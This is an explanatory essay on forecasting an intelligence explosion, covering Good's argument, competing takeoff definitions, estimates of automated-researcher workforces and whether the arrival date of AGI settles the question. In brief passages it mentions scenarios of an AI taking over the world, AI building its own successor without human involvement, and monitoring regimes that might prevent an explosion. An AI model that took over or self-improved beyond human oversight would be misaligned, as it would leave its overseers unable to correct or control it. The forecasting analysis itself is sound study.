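# Forecasting an intelligence explosion: how much depends on when AGI arrives, and what else a forecast must model

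## What a forecast of an intelligence explosion predicts

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration in AI progress caused by AI itself. AI systems take on part of the work of AI research, the research produces better systems, and those systems take on more of the work, until advances that would have taken years arrive in months. Computer scientists have discussed the possibility for more than sixty years. It looks less remote now that AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, which was not true even a year ago, as Chan, Winter and colleagues note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Economists, forecasters and AI companies publish estimates of whether and when an explosion will happen, but the estimates are hard to compare because people use the same terms for different events.

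### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better machines. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

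Most of the later dispute is about Good's word "unquestionably". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out that Good took for granted that the process would repeat, with each machine building another that is better than itself at building machines. But repetition is not enough, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, a smarter designer may progress no faster than its predecessor. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise in 2010. His "proportionality thesis" says that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats that premise as something to measure. In its models, Good's explosion need not happen, either because ideas get harder to find or because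 the process runs short of something that better AI cannot supply.

Good's argument also doesn't imply when an intelligence explosion would happen or how fast it would be. Forecasters today want to predict both. Good starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone, while most of them start earlier, with AI that does only some of the research.

### The feedback loop and what goes into it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive tasks humans can. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all of those tasks. Takeoff is the transition from one specified level of capability to a much higher one, and its speed is measured by how long the transition takes.

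A feedback loop drives a takeoff, but feedback loops are common and most are weak. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, illustrates this with Google. Suppose the company makes web search 10% faster. If its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching the web, the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives sooner, but by too little for anyone to notice. The loop in AI research could be stronger because AI might eventually do much more of the work of improving AI.

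That work has two main inputs. One is the labour of thinking of ideas, writing code, running experiments and making sense of the results. The other is computing power, or "compute", which researchers need in large amounts for experiments as well as for training the models they release. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, while the rest went into experiments and other training that never directly shaped a public product.

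Once AI systems do the research, the two inputs are no longer separate, because AI labour runs on chips. In the simplest model, which Ord sets out, the amount of AI labour equals the compute devoted to research multiplied by how efficiently the AI uses it. An algorithm that halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher doubles the research workforce with no new chips, but it does not double the compute available for experiments. Much of the disagreement about intelligence explosions is about how much that matters.

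Forecasters also separate hardware advances, which are better chips or more of them, from software advances. Chan and colleagues use "software" to cover data, algorithms, code and the way a lab organises its research. In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson combines hardware and software into one measure, effective compute, which is the quantity of computation multiplied by the quality of the software. In his illustration, one unit of training computation with 2025 software might be worth ten units with 2020 software.

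A lab can use a better algorithm almost at once, but it can't use a better chip design until the necessary factories and data centres are built, which takes years. Much recent work therefore concerns a software-driven explosion, in which methods improve very fast while the stock of chips stays about the same.

### "Recursive self-improvement"

The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, a term that causes confusion because people use it in different ways. In a July 2026 note, two researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses risks from frontier AI, found people using it for almost every strength of feedback. Some, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, use it whenever AI helps to improve AI at all. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, uses it only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic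 use it to mean a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy.

Clark, quoted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), distinguishes a "maximalist" version of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI autonomously builds its successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which the labs' productivity gains start to compound. Ord uses the term more broadly, including for cases where humans still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon fade.

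Recursive self-improvement has begun in the loosest sense, since AI has been helping with AI research for years, but in Favaro and Clark's sense it had not begun when they wrote in June 2026. Cunningham and his co-authors stopped using the term for technical purposes, which seems sensible.

### Four questions inside one forecast

Forecasting an intelligence explosion means answering at least four questions: when the acceleration starts, whether it sustains itself, how fast it goes and where it stops. The answers can be surprisingly independent of one another.

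An intelligence explosion need not start when AGI arrives. Bostrom put the important moment at "crossover", the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work. In Davidson's model, research speeds up gradually as AI takes over more tasks, with no such moment, and much of the speed-up comes before AGI. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, has proposed several markers along the way, which Cunningham includes in his survey. "Adequacy" is the first point at which a sector could keep running, though poorly, with no humans in it. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the humans would. At "supremacy", removing the humans would raise productivity. Years could separate these points, and a forecaster could defend any of them as the start of the explosion.

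To test whether an acceleration sustains itself, Cunningham and colleagues hold fixed everything that comes from outside the loop, such as the number of human researchers and the supply of training compute. If the growth rate then falls as the technology improves, progress is fizzling out, and if it stays constant, growth is exponential. If it rises, they call the result a self-sustaining acceleration. A lab that doubles its pace by hiring more people and buying more chips has not shown that its acceleration is self-sustaining. Passing the test once doesn't guarantee that the acceleration will continue, because AI may help with only some parts of building a model. For example, if the code that runs the chips already reaches half of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", where progress accelerates and then stalls on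 the parts AI has not helped with.

In a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra supposes that sometime in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. People with a "fast takeoff" view expect vastly superhuman AI within months and, soon afterwards, technologies that humans would have needed centuries to develop. People with a "slow" view think the feedback loop also has to run through physical factories, but still expect the world to become unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect research to go modestly faster, or AI to do no more than prevent a slowdown. People could hold any of these views about speed and still agree on 2028, though Cotra adds that in practice those who expect a slower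 takeoff will probably also expect it to start later.

Forecasters pay the least attention to where an intelligence explosion stops. Cunningham and colleagues use "explosion" in a strict sense from the mathematics of growth, meaning that capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this of a real system. He thinks such curves describe part of the path well, but that growth levels off into a plateau when it meets some limit. The height of the plateau matters enormously, and the early part of the curve may show little about it.

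An explosion can also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues model a case in which AI rapidly improves at the skills that feed back into AI research, mainly those where a computer can check the answer, while the broader abilities that most of the economy needs keep improving at their old rate.

### Where forecasters start and stop the clock

Bostrom measured takeoff as the time from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) describes Bostrom's endpoint as an intelligence vastly greater than that of all present-day humanity combined.

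Davidson thought the more important disagreement was about the period before human-level AI, when AI is already enormously useful but cannot yet do everything. He measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that adopting the AI would be profitable, that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority, and that there are enough chips to run as many copies as the work requires. He concedes that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a single success such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. Automating 20% of cognitive tasks would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year, since workers receive about half of a world output of $100 trillion and AI would be doing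 a fifth of their work.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) starts from a narrower skill. Written for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, it forecasts the time from a "superhuman coder" to superintelligence. With 5% of its compute, a company could run thirty times as many of these coders as it has human researchers, and each would finish coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best programmer. People might still have to decide which experiments are worth running. The forecast's definition of superintelligence is less demanding than Bostrom's. At every cognitive task, the AI's lead over the best human professional must be twice that professional's lead over the median one.

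Other definitions have no capability milestones. Chan and colleagues call it an intelligence explosion when AI-driven acceleration compresses advances that would otherwise take years into months or less. Applying this definition requires estimating how long the same advances would have taken without the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues' definition, a self-sustaining acceleration, specifies a mechanism and not a speed, so the acceleration could in principle be quite slow.

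Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a definition based on the economy, and AI Impacts, a research group, presents it alongside Bostrom's. Under this definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Otherwise it is fast. AI Impacts looked for equally abrupt jumps in history and found only one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and most likely another in the six millennia before that; the industrial revolution was not abrupt enough to qualify.

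World output is at least measurable, but Daniel Kokotajlo considers it overrated for this purpose in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. Davidson cautions that AI capabilities could grow explosively while bottlenecks keep the economic effects small or late. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson separates "capabilities takeoff" (what AI can do) from "impact takeoff" (what AI changes).

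### One history, several verdicts

An invented history shows how far apart these definitions can be. The dates below are chosen for the arithmetic and are not a prediction.

- January 2027: AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks.
- January 2035: a company builds the superhuman coder.
- January 2037: AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks, which is AGI.
- October 2037: AI reaches superintelligence, by Bostrom's standard as well as that of *AI 2027*.

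Suppose businesses adopt AI slowly. World output grows by 3% in 2027, annual growth rises gradually to 10% by 2037, and output then doubles during 2038. Suppose also that human researchers without AI help would have needed twenty years to make the progress in AI that occurred between January and October 2037.

| Definition | Measurement in this history | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson: 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | 10 years | Slow; he gave only a 20% chance to anything longer |
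| Kokotajlo and Lifland: superhuman coder to superintelligence | 2 years 9 months | Nearly three times their median of about a year |
| Bostrom: human level to superintelligence | 9 months | Moderate |
| Christiano: a four-year doubling of output before a one-year doubling | No four-year doubling before 2038 | Fast |
| Chan and colleagues: years of advances in months | 20 years of advances in 9 months | An intelligence explosion |
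| Cunningham and colleagues: acceleration with outside inputs fixed | The dates do not settle it | Unknown |

Christiano's and Davidson's definitions give different verdicts on this takeoff. It is fast by Christiano's, because four years of growth at 10% raise output by only 46%, so output does not double over four years before it first doubles in one. Yet AI took a decade to go from a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them, which is the period Davidson measures. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes how this can happen when AI makes up so little of the economy for so long that its growth barely affects total output until it is about to dominate.

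The last row is blank for a different reason. A list of milestones doesn't show how much the company's stock of chips grew. If the stock tripled during 2037, the new chips might have contributed as much as the feedback loop to the rapid progress to superintelligence. The same progress with no new chips would be strong evidence of a self-sustaining acceleration.

Even the nine-month gap depends on how people define AGI. Cotra observes that those who expect AGI within a year or two tend to have a milder version in mind, which exaggerates the time they expect between AGI and superintelligence. If someone in this history had declared AGI in January 2033 because a system could do most office work, Bostrom's gap would have been four years and nine months instead of nine months, with the same machines.

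## The view that the arrival date of AGI settles most of the question

The simplest way to forecast an intelligence explosion is to forecast AGI and add a short delay. On this view, building AGI is the hard part. Once a company has AGI, it can make copies and speed them up, the copies take over AI research, and superintelligence follows so soon that only the arrival date of AGI is worth arguing about.

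For years, Bostrom held both parts of this view, that the arrival date of human-level AI is uncertain and that superintelligence would probably follow soon after. In *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay that came before his book of that name, he wrote that nobody could know whether human-level AI would take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries. He thought the step from there to superintelligence was "likely to be much quicker" regardless, and described one scenario in which it would take weeks or hours. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, a 2014 article for The Conversation, he again said he had no strong opinion about when human-level AI would arrive, but still expected superintelligence "shortly thereafter".

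### Copying and speed

Each human researcher takes a couple of decades to educate, whereas a company trains an AI system once and then pays only for the chips that each extra copy runs on. Bostrom argued in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) that if one AI becomes eminent in a field, others can load its program or its weights (the numbers that store what a neural network has learned) and perform equally well at once. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applies this to an AI company in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The company would teach one automated researcher its code and methods, then copy it. The copies would work day and night and could share what they learn.

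Speed is a separate advantage. Bostrom argued in 1998 that AI would pull ahead even if nobody improved the software, because the same AI would think twice as fast every 18 months as chips doubled in speed. Faster chips alone wouldn't produce a short gap, since five doublings would take seven and a half years and make the AI 32 times as fast.

The gap shrinks if the AI designs the chips. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this the "speed explosion" and quotes a 1996 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk who later marked his article obsolete. Suppose it takes two years of work to double computing speed. The first doubling after human-level AI takes two years, but the designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year and the third six months. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds four years however many doublings there are. This holds only if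 every step, including building the factories, speeds up as much as the thinking does.

A company can also make a model run faster on the chips it already has by running fewer copies. Aschenbrenner uses an estimate by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt that k³ copies of a model can be replaced with one copy that runs k² times as fast. With k = 5, one copy running 25 times as fast replaces 125 copies. The company loses four-fifths of its total output, but a chain of reasoning that would have taken 25 days takes one day.

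Aschenbrenner expects the equivalent of 100 million automated researchers, each working at a hundred times human speed soon after automation begins. He concludes that they could make a decade of algorithmic progress, roughly a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency, in a year. He reaches this estimate even though he assumes that a millionfold increase in research effort would make progress only ten times faster. He also argues that the increase doesn't have to start a self-sustaining loop, because going from hundreds of researchers to hundreds of millions would produce a large one-off gain even if progress slowed later.

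### How many researchers one company could run

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of this workforce in the supplement to their paper. They count tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. OpenAI alone has enough chips for running models to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues take as one researcher's working day. So:

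10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

That is 20 million. They allow for a researcher-day to take ten times more or fewer tokens, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers.

The method comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) by the research group Epoch AI, which tried two ways of converting tokens into an equivalent number of people. One assumes people think at about 380 words a minute. The other uses the number of tokens that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, needed for software tasks that take a person an hour.

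| Estimate | Tokens produced per day | Tokens equal to one person's day | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 10 trillion | 500,000 | 20 million |
| Epoch AI, from the speed of human thought | 19 trillion | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Epoch AI, from software tasks | 19 trillion | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 million to 24 million |
| Aschenbrenner, for 2027 | 24 trillion | 144,000, thinking round the clock | About 100 million, with half the chips kept for experiments |

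Epoch AI combined its two methods to get a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It also divided the chips' total computation by a rough estimate of the human brain's and got only about 100,000. These figures cover only tasks that AI could already do, so the 7 million AI workers could not have replaced 7 million employees. Chan and colleagues instead suppose that AI has reached expert level at AI research and ask how many such experts the chips would support.

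Their answer assumes that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's systems, and the tenfold range doesn't cover this assumption. Aschenbrenner argues for something similar. Under the scaling laws he uses, the cost of running a model grows with the square root of its effective training compute, so a hundredfold increase in that compute would make each token ten times as expensive. But about half of the increase in orders of magnitude, or a factor of ten, comes from better algorithms. If those algorithms also make models ten times cheaper to run, the two effects cancel. This is plausible for the price of a token, but the total cost also depends on the number of tokens, and the first system to match expert researchers might do so only by reasoning at enormous length.

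The estimate of 20 million could be much too high and still leave more automated researchers than a large lab has employees. It uses all the chips OpenAI has for running models, including those that serve its customers. If the company gave research only a tenth of them, and the first expert-level AI cost ten times as much to run as today's systems, there would still be 200,000 automated researchers. With all the chips, running costs would have to be 4,000 times today's to reduce the workforce to 5,000, which is closer to the number of people a large lab employs.

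Even that might only be a delay. In *The plunging price of thought* (2026), Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. At that rate, a 4,000-fold excess would disappear in a little over three years. So an expensive first AGI doesn't refute the copying argument, but it could lengthen the gap from months to years.

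The bigger weakness is that the number of researchers doesn't by itself determine how fast research progresses. Chan and colleagues list four things that could slow the workforce down: diminishing returns, limited compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes such as training runs that take a long time however many researchers there are. They also note that a single genius may be worth more than any number of mediocre researchers. Copies share the first system's abilities, so a great deal depends on how capable that system is.

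### Who holds this view

Yudkowsky once held an extreme version of this view. In *When Is “Soon”?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson, who debated him, describes it as a single, apparently harmless machine in a basement growing so powerful over a weekend that it takes over the world. If that were right, the gap between AGI and an intelligence explosion would be too short to matter to any forecast. According to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, few people now think an explosion could happen overnight, because experiments and training runs take time.

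Aschenbrenner is the best-known recent advocate of this view, though he hedges more than his reputation suggests. He thinks AI could go from AGI to superintelligence in "perhaps in less than one year", but also that the last tenth of a researcher's job might be especially hard to automate, which could add a couple of years. In his slower schedule, AI makes research 1.5 to 2 times faster in 2026 or 2027, at least three times faster a year later, and at least ten times faster in 2028 or 2029.

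The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has come close to the same position. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and superintelligence to follow soon afterwards, by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

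Chan and colleagues don't hold the view, and neither do forecasters such as Davidson, Kokotajlo and Lifland, who model the gap instead of assuming it is short. Many other people use AGI dates only as shorthand for how soon AI will transform the world. The usual word, "timelines", covers several different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), which has a section headed "Time Until What?", the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collects the timelines that people revised that November. Patel's timeline is for superintelligence, while Paul Christiano's concerns the risk that AI takes over.

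### Arrival date plus gap

Chalmers argued in 2010 that human-level AI would arrive "before long", AI more intelligent than any human "soon after", and superintelligence "soon after" that. On this forecast, the time until superintelligence is the sum of one long wait and two shorter ones. He cautiously took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thought years would not be unreasonable for the shorter waits.

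The start date of an explosion is likewise the arrival date of AGI plus a gap. If the errors in the two are independent, the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares, so the larger error affects the total much more than the smaller one. The figures below are illustrative, and the errors are standard deviations in years.

| | Distant forecast | Near forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the arrival date | 5 | 0.5 |
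| Error in the gap | 1 | 2 |
| Total error | √(25 + 1) ≈ 5.1 | √(0.25 + 4) ≈ 2.1 |
| Error left if someone reveals the exact arrival date | 1 | 2 |

Learning when AGI will arrive removes most of the uncertainty in the distant forecast but almost none in the near one. The view can therefore be right for someone who thinks AGI is decades away and wrong for someone who expects it next year, even if they agree completely on how AGI leads to an explosion.

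When Bostrom and Chalmers wrote, it was realistic to expect AGI to be far off. Chalmers collected earlier predictions: Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Yudkowsky a singularity by 2021, and Vinge greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Chalmers himself thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100 but would have been surprised to see it within thirty years. With the arrival date so uncertain, a few years more or less between human-level AI and superintelligence hardly mattered.

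A decade ago, people disagreed about whether AGI was twenty years away or more than a century, as Cotra (2026) recalls in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*. Today, even people who are relatively sceptical of extreme risks often expect it within five or ten years. They still disagree about how long superintelligence will take to follow. 80,000 Hours describes two camps, one expecting an intelligence explosion that takes 3 to 12 months and the other a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years. These figures describe the length of the acceleration, so they also bear on the wait for superintelligence, and the disagreement about them is now larger than many people's uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. Someone who is confident in the first camp's view can still treat the arrival date as the main unknown, but that confidence has to come from evidence about the time between AGI and superintelligence,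 which a better forecast of AGI's arrival won't provide.

In *What comes after AGI?*, Genewein (2026), a research scientist at Google DeepMind, describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence: scaling up models and data, a shift to a new technological paradigm, better coordination among AI agents, and recursive self-improvement. The ability to copy AI systems and run them faster matters most for the last two. If superintelligence also needs a new paradigm, a forecaster who knows when AGI will arrive may still have little basis for estimating how long that shift will take.

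The two errors may be correlated. As Cotra points out, a forecaster with a milder version of AGI in mind will give an earlier date and a longer gap. The workforce estimate suggests that a later arrival could also shorten the gap, because AGI would have more chips to run on and might start with many more copies. But Cotra also expects people who foresee a slow takeoff to foresee a late start, which would link later dates with longer gaps. In the near case, a moderate correlation wouldn't make the arrival date settle most of the question, because with a correlation of 0.5 in either direction, knowing the exact date would still leave an error of about 1.7 years.

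A more serious problem is that the sum assumes an explosion happens at all. Chalmers made his conclusion conditional on there being no "defeaters" (disasters, a lack of motivation, or active efforts to prevent an explosion). The acceleration could also fizzle out for technical reasons. According to 80,000 Hours, experts give a 40–60% chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct, but only a 10% chance that AI becomes vastly more capable than humans within two years of AGI, which the article's author thinks is too low. Widening the error bar on the gap doesn't account for the possibility that an explosion never comes. If a forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2035, and an explosion a 50% chance of ever following it, the chance of an explosion following AGI by 2035 is at most 40%.

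The gap could even be negative. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers first. He expects it to match the best experts in every other field only after automated research has made a great deal of progress in a single year. If he is right, the explosion starts before AGI arrives and produces it.

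## The view that automated AI research is the trigger, not AGI

If an intelligence explosion can start before AGI arrives, the obvious candidate for its trigger is AI that can do AI research. Reed (2026) writes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that almost the default story of AI progress is that general superintelligence will come soon after companies automate AI research, though he doesn't believe it himself.

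On this view, AGI is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explosion. An AI could design a better AI without being able to run a hospital or argue a court case. And an AI with those abilities wouldn't set off an explosion if its research achieved little or cost more than it was worth.

AI research is a cognitive task, so any AGI can do it. AI that can do AI research must therefore arrive no later than AGI, but people disagree about how much earlier. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts one such milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone for its research than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The definition requires only the skills used in AI research.

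### Explosions without AGI, and AGI without an explosion

An intelligence explosion could begin with a system that nobody would call AGI. Suppose a company builds a system that beats its best staff at writing training code, running experiments and interpreting the results, but can't negotiate a contract or plan a building. The company can run many copies of it, and their discoveries make the next system better at the same work. The gains might then spread to everything else and produce AGI within months, or they might stay mostly within research and similar skills.

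AGI could also arrive without an explosion. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) describes an "intelligence fizzle" in which engineers build AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, but no easy discoveries remain, and millions of these AIs achieve only slightly more than one. In the simplest version, w units of work on improving the AI yield a gain of log(w), and reinvesting that gain raises the total to log(w + log(w)). With natural logarithms and w = 1,000,000, the initial gain is about 13.8, and the feedback from reinvesting it adds only about 0.00001.

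Yudkowsky doesn't expect a fizzle. He argues that evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that gains in intelligence don't require exponentially more effort. He admits this is a great simplification. Estimates of the returns to AI research itself are better evidence.

Cost is another possible reason for a fizzle. In Yudkowsky's scenario, humans remain cheaper than AI for most skilled work, so AI does few of the jobs it could do. The same could happen in a lab if its first expert-level AI researcher cost more to run than a team of people. Falling costs would probably solve that problem in time, but they wouldn't help much if research gets harder too fast, because the extra AI researchers the lab could afford would accomplish little.

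AGI and the explosion could also arrive together. The ability to keep learning on the job for months might be the last thing AI lacks for both research and most other work. One advance would then produce both, and a correct forecast of when AGI arrives would also give the start of the explosion. But this would depend on how the abilities happened to develop, so a forecaster would need some reason to expect it.

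### What Yudkowsky and Bostrom put in place of a date

Yudkowsky thought the important quantity was the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more capable a system becomes when it uses its capability to improve itself. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. It would die out if k was below 1 and grow if k was above 1. At k = 1.0006, the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down. Fermi had worked out in advance roughly how many layers of uranium it would take to reach k = 1, but someone who just kept adding bricks and watching the instruments would have had little warning before the reaction took off.

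The comparison suggests why a date for AGI isn't enough. Knowing when the builders will add the 57th layer is useful only if you also know what k will be. Yudkowsky thought nobody understood intelligence well enough to calculate k as Fermi had, but he hoped to establish whether k would exceed 1 for self-improving AI.

He proposed studying these returns separately from other issues, such as whether a monitoring regime might prevent an explosion, whether the world economy might collapse first, and whether an AI might prefer not to improve as fast as it could. His list is open-ended, but it doesn't name the arrival date. He discusses the date near the end of the paper, among the things he would love to know but sees no way to find out. His own median differed by 45 years from that of Carl Shulman, another researcher, and he concluded, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!" So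 he thought the date mattered, but that people could make progress on the returns without knowing it.

Yudkowsky also thought Good had set the starting point much too high. Good's machine surpasses humans at every intellectual activity, which Yudkowsky calls "far more than necessary". Natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding or foresight, so a process doesn't have to be cleverer than a human to produce something as clever as one. He guessed, based mostly on ignorance by his own account, that an explosion would need much more than a better optimising compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster) but significantly less than a fast von Neumann running in parallel. Such an AI might be excellent at computer science and still poor at persuading people. He also thought progress could be less gradual, with AI contributing very little to its own improvement until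 it can do computer science about as well as people do.

Bostrom's version is a ratio, which *Superintelligence 6* gives as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each gain takes. The ratio of the two has no term for human-level intelligence. If humans contribute a fixed effort H and the AI contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence I, optimization power is H + cI. Bostrom's crossover comes when cI exceeds H. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth approaches exponential. If it rises in proportion to I, growth approaches linear, and if it rises faster than that, progress slows. AGI could fall anywhere on any of these curves.

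It is hard to predict how the two terms will change. A commenter in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion argued that Bostrom's main reasons to expect low recalcitrance, such as spare hardware and a large stock of unread text, were one-off gains that developers would probably use up before reaching human-level AI. That was a good prediction about text, since companies now train models on much of the internet long before the models reach human level at everything. The commenter concluded that the case for a fast takeoff had to rest on an enormous increase in optimization power. Automated AI research is the most plausible source of such an increase.

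### Why AI research could come early

Chan and colleagues give several reasons why companies might automate AI research before most other work. The work is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success. Automating it would give a company a large advantage over its competitors. AI companies also understand their own workflows better than anyone else does, and have more data about them. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long research projects by mid-2028, though they note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

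An experiment in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows how much a clear measure helps. Researchers gave a group of AI agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The scale ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers scored 23% in about a week. The agents scored 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

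In *Import AI 455*, the May 2026 issue of his newsletter, Clark gave a 60% or higher chance that by the end of 2028 AI could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. He expected a demonstration with a smaller model first, because the leading models are expensive and take many people to build. He thought AI could already automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering, but was unsure how much of the research it could do.

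Patel's argument starts from progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and by the autumn of 2026 an AI had taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In an essay that Patel quotes, Ord objects that AI is automating proof, but there is very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the Millennium Prize problem anyway.

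He then argues that this weakness matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians often care about an obscure conjecture because of the ideas it might lead to. An AI company mainly cares whether a new method makes training more efficient or the model smarter, and can use the method without a theory of why it works. Persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields could therefore achieve a lot. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind most current language models. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers had already identified attention, its central mechanism, as useful.

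The analogy between mathematics and AI research is weaker for checking results. A computer can verify a formal proof conclusively and with little compute, but a new training method has to be tested in experiments on scarce chips, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Progress in mathematics is good evidence that AI can search for solutions to well-defined problems, but much weaker evidence about how fast a lab can test the methods AI finds.

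Patel forecasts superintelligence by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027, in large part because of the analogy with mathematics. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, stresses that he isn't assuming general ability at the start. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job. He expects AI that is disproportionately good at machine-learning research to make as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and he expects that progress to produce general ability.

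### The arrival date as a result of the loop

If Patel is right, the arrival date of AGI depends on how strong the feedback is, so a forecast can't use that date as an independent starting point for predicting the feedback.

Let D be the amount of progress still needed for AGI, in years at today's pace, and let s(t) be the pace at time t as a multiple of today's. AGI arrives at the time T for which

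∫₀ᵀ s(t) dt = D

Suppose D is 10, starting from the end of 2026. At a constant pace, AGI arrives at the end of 2036. If AI's contribution doubles the pace after two years and again two years later, the first four years provide 2 + 4 = 6 years of progress and the fifth provides the other 4, so AGI arrives at the end of 2031. A forecaster who extended today's trend to 2036, and then added a gap before the explosion, would predict that the explosion starts at least five years after AI-driven acceleration had already produced AGI.

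Some forecasters already calculate the date this way. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, predict when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Their preferred method starts with the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers. They subtract 1 from this factor, estimate how long the remainder takes to double, and extend the trend until it reaches the level they expect of an automated coder. For example, if engineers work three times as fast, the remainder is 2. After one doubling it is 4, so they work five times as fast.

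In November 2026 METR estimated how much AI was accelerating progress at Anthropic, and the figure was higher than the AI Futures Project had expected. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the project's forecasters, had previously given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Because the estimated feedback from AI to AI research was stronger, the forecasters moved their dates earlier. Lifland and colleagues report that all of them then thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown.

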